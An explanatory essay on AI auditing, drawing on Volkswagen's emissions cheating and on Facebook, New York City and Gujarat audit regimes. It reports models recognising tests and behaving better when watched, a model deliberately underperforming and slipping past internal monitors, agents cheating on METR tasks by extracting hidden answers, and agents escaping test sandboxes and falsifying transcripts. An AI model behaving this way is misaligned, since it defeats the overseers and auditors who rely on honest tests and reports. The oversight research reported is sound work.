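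The people who exposed the fraud weren't looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesels could run cleanly, according to CAFEE (2019), the emissions centre at West Virginia University. The council paid the centre to test three European diesels on American roads. Project slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000.

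Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them through Californian cities, along highways and into the hills (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Both were Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, though it reached about ten times the limit on a hilly route. The researchers also had the two Volkswagens tested on rollers at a Californian state laboratory, where both passed, one with about half the permitted emissions and the other with just over a third.

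The road results alone would not have proved much. The United States had no on-road standard for cars, and Dan Carder, one of the researchers, says in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that emissions three or four times higher on the road than in the laboratory would not surprise him. Hills can explain some excess, as the BMW showed. It was much harder to explain why the same car passed comfortably in the laboratory but emitted at least 15 times the limit on the road.

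Even then, Volkswagen took 16 months to admit the cheating. The researchers delivered their report in May 2014, and a voluntary recall followed in December. The company's engineers admitted to the cheating on 3 September 2015, after the EPA and the state regulator had demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, about 60,000 times the cost of the outside test.

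The EPA now adds what it calls special testing, in which it varies the standard schedules, invents new ones and measures cars on the road. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, this has exposed violations by other manufacturers. It works well against software like Volkswagen's, which recognised one kind of test and treated everything else as ordinary driving, so any unfamiliar test would expose it. A more cautious manufacturer could program the emissions controls to stay on unless the software detected strong signs that nobody was measuring. That manufacturer would gain less from cheating but be far harder to catch, and AI evaluators have to allow for the same possibility.

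### Models that recognise a test

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to do so. This ability is called *evaluation awareness*. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model might exploit it by doing worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities, or by appearing more cooperative than it is.

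In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about his work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) describes how quickly models' awareness of being tested has grown. Apollo first saw it arise spontaneously in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose output mentioned in 1% or 2% of cases that it might be in a test. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published research showing that the share of cases in which a model's reasoning showed awareness of a test rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version from one experimental training run. The late version also regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. In another, much shorter training run, the researchers removed every example that mentioned being tested, but awareness still increased.

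To see whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they deleted passages about being tested, and less common when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. So at least some of the good behaviour in tests occurred because the models thought they were being tested. The effect was only partial, and Hobbhahn isn't sure why. The 20.6% is hard to interpret because it counts only what the model wrote down, and Hobbhahn asks how far anyone should trust the remaining 80%.

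White-box access gives auditors a tool that the emissions testers didn't have. Anthropic identified signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content and suppressed them. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. An auditor could use the same technique to estimate how a model would behave if it didn't recognise the test. Apollo Research (2026) cites evaluation awareness as a reason for giving auditors white-box access. The estimate would be rough, since suppressing a signal may change more than the model's recognition of tests.

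### Who is asking

A model may also adjust its behaviour to the person it is talking to. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues describe an experiment on this in *User awareness in frontier models*, which Transluce published in August 2026. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which shows the model the account holder's email address. They ran the same tasks under 280 identities, in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The model had to predict its own conduct in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a borderline harmful request.

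With well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problem. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower out of 10 and reasoned before answering borderline requests 10 percentage points more often. The invented employees of AI organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction. The effect was much larger for some individuals. With the name of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 percentage points less confident that it would act as predicted and 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious.

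These effects are mostly small, and the researchers found nothing obviously harmful in them. The model did not always make itself look safer. For example, it gave Askell more help with borderline requests than it gave most people. This was nothing like Volkswagen's cheating, but it is awkward for auditors, who are among the people models recognise. The name of Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, produced one of the two largest overall shifts. Other companies' models behaved similarly. Askell's name lowered the confidence of 22 of 24 models, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount.

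Auditors can avoid some of this by working under ordinary names, though models can identify some authors by their writing style alone. Invented names can also hide a problem, because a model that treats a particular powerful person differently would show nothing unusual in a test that includes only fictional people. Auditors probably need to run the same task under both real and invented names, as Transluce did, because comparing the results reveals more than either result alone, as with the Volkswagens.

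### Reasoning that is harder to read

A model's written reasoning used to make these effects easier to spot. In Transluce's experiment, an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, mentioned who the user was in 30% of its reasoning. The latest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3% of the time, though their behaviour still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models and did so 63% of the time.

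OpenAI reported a related change when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. The model card, the technical document that accompanies a release, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", as quoted by The Stack.

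OpenAI stresses that it mostly saw this when it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or less detection. To use invented figures, if a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misdeeds and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags for the same number of misdeeds. OpenAI also changed Astra's training in ways meant to improve its behaviour, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the number of flags alone isn't enough to tell how much.

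METR (2026) had described this difficulty in June, when it assessed Sol. It found the model's frequent and obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It might worry more, it said, if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought ordinary pre-release tests could not show whether a model had done so, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

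The decline in readable reasoning also undermines an earlier audit. In the spring, METR argued that monitoring would probably work because the best models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. In September, OpenAI released Astra, a model whose written reasoning revealed less. It uses *looped transformers*, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

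### Watching ordinary use

If models recognise tests, auditors could observe them when they are not being tested. In Krywko's article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors should sample a model when "it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that this does not let auditors anticipate new problems.

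The Volkswagen case supports both. Measuring the cars' emissions in ordinary driving exposed the fraud after years of laboratory tests had missed it. But Volkswagen had been selling the cars since model year 2009, and the researchers didn't test them on the road until 2013. A delay of several years was bad but tolerable for air pollution, and it would be unacceptable if the problem were a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

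Sampling also works badly for rare events. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, an auditor needs to sample about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the formula in the first section. Privacy also limits sampling, since even METR's staff inside Anthropic cannot see customer data.

OpenAI's simulation suggests a compromise in which a developer takes tasks that people gave to an earlier model and runs a new model on them before release. These tasks should look more like ordinary use than invented scenarios do, and the results arrive early enough to act on. The method partly answers Steinhardt's objection, but only for the kinds of work that people already give to AI. A more capable model will attract new uses that nobody has records of yet, so auditors still need invented tests for those.

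### How quickly a finding expires

A test can become too easy for a model even if the model does not recognise it as a test. METR's best-known measurement is the *50% time horizon*. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes this as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. When METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

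| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Because its own test was limited, it based this conclusion on the general trend in AI and on other test results supplied by OpenAI, the company it was assessing. OpenAI also had the right to approve the report, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise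 as formal oversight.

Better tasks would help for a while. How long depends on the rate of progress. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/4)

That is a factor of eight between annual audits, about 1.7 between quarterly audits and about 1.2 between monthly ones. A company whose best model could do a day's work at one annual audit would have a model that could do eight days' work by the next.

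The same formula gives an expiry date. If an auditor judges a company's models safe because they would need *m* times their present horizon to be dangerous, the judgment lasts for

4 × log₂(*m*) months

At this rate of progress, a finding with a twofold margin stays valid for four months, and an annual audit needs an eightfold margin to stay valid until the next one. But the confidence interval for Sol's lowest estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold range. The uncertainty in that single measurement was therefore as large as a year of progress, and more frequent audits would not reduce it.

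The calculation applies to a company's newest model. A finding about one unchanged product lasts longer, until configuration drift or a new tool changes what the product can do. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore suggests retesting after particular events: when a model beats the previous best on general tests, when the developer connects it to something like web search, or when outside research gives users new ways to draw out its abilities. Scheduling retests around these events works better than using the calendar alone, because a company can change its products several times in a quarter or not at all. However, the company is usually the one that has to notice and report these events.

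Some findings turn out to have been wrong from the start. After AI models reached real organisations' systems during supposedly isolated security tests, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three such cases. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that evaluators should record the exact configuration of every run, so that if they later discover a fault in a test, they can tell customers which old results it affects. This would take much less work than repeating every test, and auditors could promise it in their reports.

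### Testing before training has finished

Apollo Research doubts that testing only a finished model can rule out scheming. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) sets out when such a test would fail. A scheming model escapes detection only if it is both careful enough not to misbehave seriously where its developers can see and too obscure in its reasoning for anyone to work out what it would have done in other circumstances. An earlier version with the same aims might be clumsier, or its reasoning easier to follow. The experimental run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% gives this some support, since the early version showed far fewer signs of suspecting a test.

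Besides saved versions and training data, Apollo wants a record of how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose a developer sees alarming passages in a model's reasoning and trains it on examples of nicer reasoning. Each round of this training could be defensible, but many rounds would in effect train the model to write reasoning that looks harmless. Only the full record would reveal that pattern. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers such records, according to Mowshowitz.

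These assessments can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release, but it is less clear that they would work. Apollo says it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and nobody has yet seen a model develop it in real use, so the methods can't be tried on a known case. If a model hid its aims successfully throughout training, earlier tests would miss them too. Apollo also has an interest in the answer, since it carries out these assessments itself. Still, there is another reason to look earlier, because training data can also show whether a developer trained the model for a particular test.

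### Monitoring all the time

Continuous monitoring seems to solve several of these problems. It leaves no gap between audits and covers the product as people actually use it. It could also make evaluation awareness harmless, because a model that behaves well whenever it is watched would always behave well if it were always watched. OpenAI has moved in this direction by monitoring all external use of Astra that involves tools.

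This works only if the monitoring has no gaps that a model can find, and METR and Redwood found at least one at OpenAI. Their review also shows that findings about monitors go out of date. According to Reuters, they assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, and published their summary on 22 October. At a four-month doubling time, the monitored models would have advanced by a factor of about 1.7 in those three months.

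Monitoring also produces many false alarms. Suppose a company's agents run 100 million sessions a month, and 100 of them involve serious misconduct. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags one innocent session in 1,000 will raise 90 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Reviewers would have to check more than 1,100 alarms for each real case. They would probably delegate most of this work to another AI, and somebody would then have to check that AI's mistakes.

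Outside auditors could measure how well a monitor works by planting incidents at unpredictable times and counting how many it catches. OpenAI already tests its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Auditors would need to write their own incidents and keep them secret so that the company could not tune the monitor to them. Repeating the test every few weeks would give a more current estimate of the detection rate than an annual audit. The estimate would still cover only misconduct that a person had thought of, and a model acting on its own might try something else.

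## Audits that the law requires

A company that volunteers for an evaluation can limit it or end it. A law can remove that choice. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo an audit every year. Governments have ordered audits of private companies many times, with mixed results. Those results depended largely on what question the auditor had to answer, who decided which companies the law covered, and who chose and paid the auditor.

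### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook of promising users privacy and then repeatedly exposing their information. Facebook settled and agreed to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. It hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

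Around 2014 the academic Aleksandr Kogan used a Facebook personality quiz to collect data about the people who took it and their friends. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook knew about the transfer by December 2015, when the Guardian reported it, and later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Yet PwC concluded in its assessment for the two years to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

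As the settlement required, PwC assessed whether Facebook had suitable controls and whether they operated throughout the period. The settlement did not require it to check whether anyone had misused users' data. If one control is a rule that app developers must promise not to sell the data they collect, for example, an assessor can confirm that every developer made the promise even if one of them later broke it.

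The lawyer Megan Gray pointed out in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that the FTC's orders call for "assessments", which can rely heavily on what management tells the assessor. The New York Times reported in November 2018 that PwC's first assessment of Facebook, in 2013, had found little evidence that the company checked whether its phone-maker partners followed its rules on data. That passage was blacked out in the public version.

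Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 and accepted a stricter order. Facebook's assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, rather than rely primarily on management's assertions. This requirement is much better, but it came about five years after Kogan collected the data.

### New York City's missing audits

New York City tried to regulate a whole class of users instead of a single offender. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the software for bias each year, and must publish a summary.

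For the main calculation, the auditor works out the share of each sex and ethnic group that the software selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If the software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. The law applies only when software replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or wasn't covered by it, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

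The city government also had trouble identifying violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know whether software rejected them. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

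### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best direct evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has long required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose clients.

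*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes an experiment in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one under the usual system for two years. For the other group, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers revisited a random selection of these plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

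Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so their errors under the usual system can't have come mainly from a lack of skill.

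The first section's formula for the value of a clean report applies to these figures. If every violation the auditors reported was real, they caught about 12% of violators (7 out of 59), and a clean report lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit only from 59% to 56%. If false passes fell by 80% overall, a clean report under the new system would have lowered that chance to about 20%, although the visits and instruments were much the same.

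Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and it probably depended on the regulator's power to order plants to close. In a related experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same researchers found that average emissions hardly changed when the regulator inspected plants about twice as often. The extra inspections mostly turned up violations too mild for the regulator to punish.

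The Gujarat audit experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most. A government that introduced a central pool but skipped the repeat visits might see much less benefit. Gujarat's auditors were also measuring something with a right answer, so two engineers at the same chimney should get similar readings. Whether an AI company has managed its risks adequately is a matter of judgment, on which honest experts could disagree.

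### What the rules on frontier AI require

Only one law in the United States requires audits of frontier AI developers. Some of the others make companies publish their safety policies, register, or report incidents. The rest organise the market for auditors without requiring anyone to hire one.

| | Is an audit required? | Who is covered | Who checks | Against what | From when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
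| **Illinois SB 315** | **Yes, every year** | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | An auditor the developer hires | The law's rules and the developer's own safety framework | January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| **California SB 53** | No, disclosure only | Mainly developers above the same thresholds | No auditor | The developer's published framework | January 2026 | Up to $1 million |
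| **New York RAISE Act** | No, disclosure and registration | Mainly developers above the same thresholds | No auditor | The developer's published framework | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | No, approval and registration of auditors | AI auditors | The state | Standards for competence and independence | SB 813's criteria are due by January 2028 | Under SB 813, loss of state designation |
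| **EU AI Act** | No regular audit, but the regulator can investigate | Providers of general-purpose AI models | The EU's AI Office, or experts it appoints | The Act's duties for such models | Enforcement since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **White House Accord** | Promised, not legally required | Six companies that signed | External auditors | The accord's principles on internal controls | September 2026 | None |

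The American thresholds, dates and fines come mostly from *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Numerical thresholds avoid one weakness of the New York City law, because a company has less room to argue about whether its revenue exceeds $500 million than about whether software "substantially assists" a manager. The compute figure is easier to fudge, though the Illinois law counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

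The EU instead gives its AI Office the power to demand documents and, if these are not enough, to test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office may ask for access to the model's source code, and it can fine a company that refuses. It doesn't have to examine every company every year. The EU does require yearly independent audits of very large online platforms, under the Digital Services Act. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois audits as part of the same trend, in which companies have to show that their processes work, not just describe them.

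### The Illinois audit

The Illinois law passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governing reports that AI companies supported the bill, perhaps partly because it mostly holds them to rules they write themselves. The law firm Akerman compares it loosely to US securities law, which makes companies disclose facts about themselves and leaves investors to judge. An Illinois auditor will report whether a developer follows its safety framework but won't decide whether its models are safe.

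The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects that a developer's framework has to address, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risk that models used internally get around the company's oversight. A developer that expects to fail an audit could still weaken its framework first, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

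The developer must give the auditor everything "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. This access is broader than under most voluntary arrangements, where the evaluator has to negotiate for each kind of record. But the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. An auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to compare this year's answers with last year's, or to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

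The audit clause covers only the section of the law on frameworks and public reports. A separate section requires companies to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. An auditor would check whether the company followed its own procedures for handling incidents, but wouldn't have to check whether it reported every serious incident to the state.

Many incidents wouldn't need reporting. The law's definition covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, there must be a catastrophe, or a model must deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might have had to report it because the agents tried to deceive their graders, but its lawyers could have argued that the attempt didn't meet the definition.

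After the audit, the developer publishes the report, with redactions to protect interests such as trade secrets and public safety. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The audit clause doesn't give the auditor the right to object publicly, which METR has at Anthropic. It entitles even the state's attorney general only to a redacted copy. Another part of the law refers to unredacted reports in the state's possession, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some by other means.

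The fines are small for companies of this size. If audits catch one breach in four, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $250,000, which a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million takes in every five hours or less. A more thorough AAL-2 audit might cost as much as the fine for skipping it. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion. Bad publicity could cost an AI company more than the Illinois fine. Investors or customers might also use a damning report in their own lawsuits, but only if the redacted version contains enough information.

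The first reports probably won't appear until well into 2028. A yearly audit also goes out of date quickly because models improve so fast. Illinois partly makes up for this by requiring summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, although developers write these themselves.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

In Illinois the developer picks and pays its auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. The law bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But auditors can still want to be rehired the next year, and in Gujarat that was enough to produce clean reports without a secret bonus.

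Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that AI evaluators have told her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI evaluation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bond's seller could shop around for the rating it wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool.

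The law also doesn't define "financial interest". A shareholding clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a joint sales business like Accenture's with Anthropic would. The audit clause doesn't limit how long a developer may keep the same auditor, either. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a ten-year limit, but even that would have come too late for Wirecard, whose books EY had approved for a decade.

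Illinois could adopt a version of the Gujarat system with little new administration. According to Latham & Watkins, the state will already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. It could add the auditors' fees to that charge, assign auditors by lot from an approved list, and have a second auditor repeat some of the audits. Suppose six developers each need a $1 million audit and the state repeats two of the six. The total would be $8 million, less than 0.3% of the companies' combined revenue even if each only just reached the threshold. An auditor tempted to overlook a problem would face a one-in-three chance that another auditor would repeat the audit.

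The shortage of qualified auditors is therefore a bigger obstacle than money. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a ready supply of auditors who could all take the same measurements. Few firms can examine a frontier AI company, and the best-qualified one may already work for a rival of the company the lottery assigns it. Latham & Watkins expects the law's requirements to shrink the field considerably at first, because accountants often lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers often lack experience of formal audits. The company would also have to show its secrets to an auditor it didn't choose, though strict confidentiality terms could make that tolerable. The state, for its part, would need staff who can judge whether a repeat audit contradicts the first or merely reflects a different opinion.

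California has started by setting rules for AI auditors, in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The first requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization", according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also decide when to suspend one, for example over a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity. The second, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

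SB 813 states that it doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor, but it offers a mild incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system to the state's standard counts as evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. A cautious company may find that worth paying for. But the company chooses its own auditor and may pay market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings.

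Some people who favour audits doubt that a legal duty improves them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then struggle to win support for deeper changes. That may well happen in Illinois. But the owners of the plants in Gujarat did not want deeper changes either, and the worst polluters among them still cut their pollution once auditors began reporting truthfully to the regulator.

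### What might change before 2028

Newsom has also asked a group of experts to recommend, in a November 2026 report, whether California should require embedded evaluators at the companies developing the most powerful AI, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. The definition may matter more, because the Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and nobody has yet agreed on any for frontier AI. If California wrote a good definition, Illinois auditors could use it from their first year.

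A bill in Congress called the Frontier Act would write testing requirements into federal law, though these would be narrower than an audit. The bill has some support in both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, backs it, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September.

A federal law could also displace the Illinois audits. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule is at least about as strict and also requires independent audits. Congress could instead override state laws altogether. President Trump has already signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Developers have more than a year to prepare for the audit or lobby for a weaker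 one.

The White House Accord is voluntary, so in its current form it could not substitute for the Illinois audit. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. They committed to using external auditors, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still largely set the terms.

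A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The FTC could bring a case against Facebook in 2011 because the company had made privacy promises and, in the FTC's view, broken them. A company that announces independent audits and then obstructs the auditor runs a similar risk. The threat of enforcement works only if someone discovers the obstruction, and it may encourage companies to promise as little as possible.

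### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is now using this kind of argument against OpenAI, which he sued on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models in secure, constantly monitored environments, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state argues that this was a deceptive business practice and that the testing itself was a public nuisance.

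No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri says the state is singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He says OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and dealt constructively with the attorney general.

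Before he sued, Bonta opened a formal investigation and, around the beginning of October, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". It told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

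METR and Redwood, which had no legal powers, got about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI by invitation in August. If the state's account is accurate, that is far more evidence than Bonta's office has so far obtained by subpoena. OpenAI had something to gain from METR, whose report could make the company's own account more believable. It could mainly expect a lawsuit from Bonta's office, and its lawyers had strong reason to hand over as little as the law allowed. Outsiders can't tell whether they handed over less than that, because companies and prosecutors often disagree about how much a subpoena covers.

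The state's position should improve now that it has sued. It can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce specific records, and OpenAI can be punished if it defies the order. It can question employees under oath, including ones who would never appear on a list of approved contacts, and former employees such as the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. It can also choose its own questions, such as why staff let the agents' run continue in June. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that decision, which is close to the centre of California's case.

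But a court has weaknesses as an auditor. It examines past events, and a case like this can take years, by which time OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times. The judge may seal much of the evidence to protect trade secrets, and if the two sides settle, the public may never see the rest. Legal force also can't recover lost evidence or correct false evidence. OpenAI has deactivated the research model behind most of the attack, and a state lawyer would need expertise like METR's to notice the passages that agents falsified in the transcripts.

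OpenAI disclosed the figure of 80 incidents in response to an official inquiry. This shows the value of compulsion, since an outside evaluator with a narrow agreement might never have learned the figure. It also shows the limits, because the figure comes from OpenAI itself. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office says the known attacks may be "just the tip of the iceberg", but the office would need a complete set of OpenAI's records to know whether they are.

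The money at stake is hard to predict. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted one violation for each Californian misled by OpenAI's statements, and there were a million of them, the penalty would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it objects to.

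A court order to change those practices could matter more than the money. Florida's attorney general has already asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless it accepts third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A California judge could likewise require OpenAI to have an outside auditor for years, as the FTC did with Facebook. If the auditor had to check only whether OpenAI had a working safety programme, the auditor could truthfully say yes while agents were breaking into other people's servers. The order would also need to require the auditor to count the break-ins, using records the auditor collected rather than a list from OpenAI.

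## Governments audited by their own institutions

California's attorney general may need a judge's help to see OpenAI's records, but some governments have given their own auditors much stronger powers over ministries. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) is an audit office, not a court of law. Under the *Government Accounts Act 2016*, it can inspect "all goods, records, documents and other information carriers" in central government, in whatever way it chooses. Ministers must give it any information it considers necessary, and dismissing a member requires a Supreme Court decision. According to its *Position and powers*, it also chooses what to audit, can see confidential material and can audit the national police.

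### Nine Dutch algorithms

In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published an audit of nine algorithms that agencies used to make or support decisions about people and businesses. The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court had written one for its *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The list covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and includes ethical questions such as fairness in all four areas.

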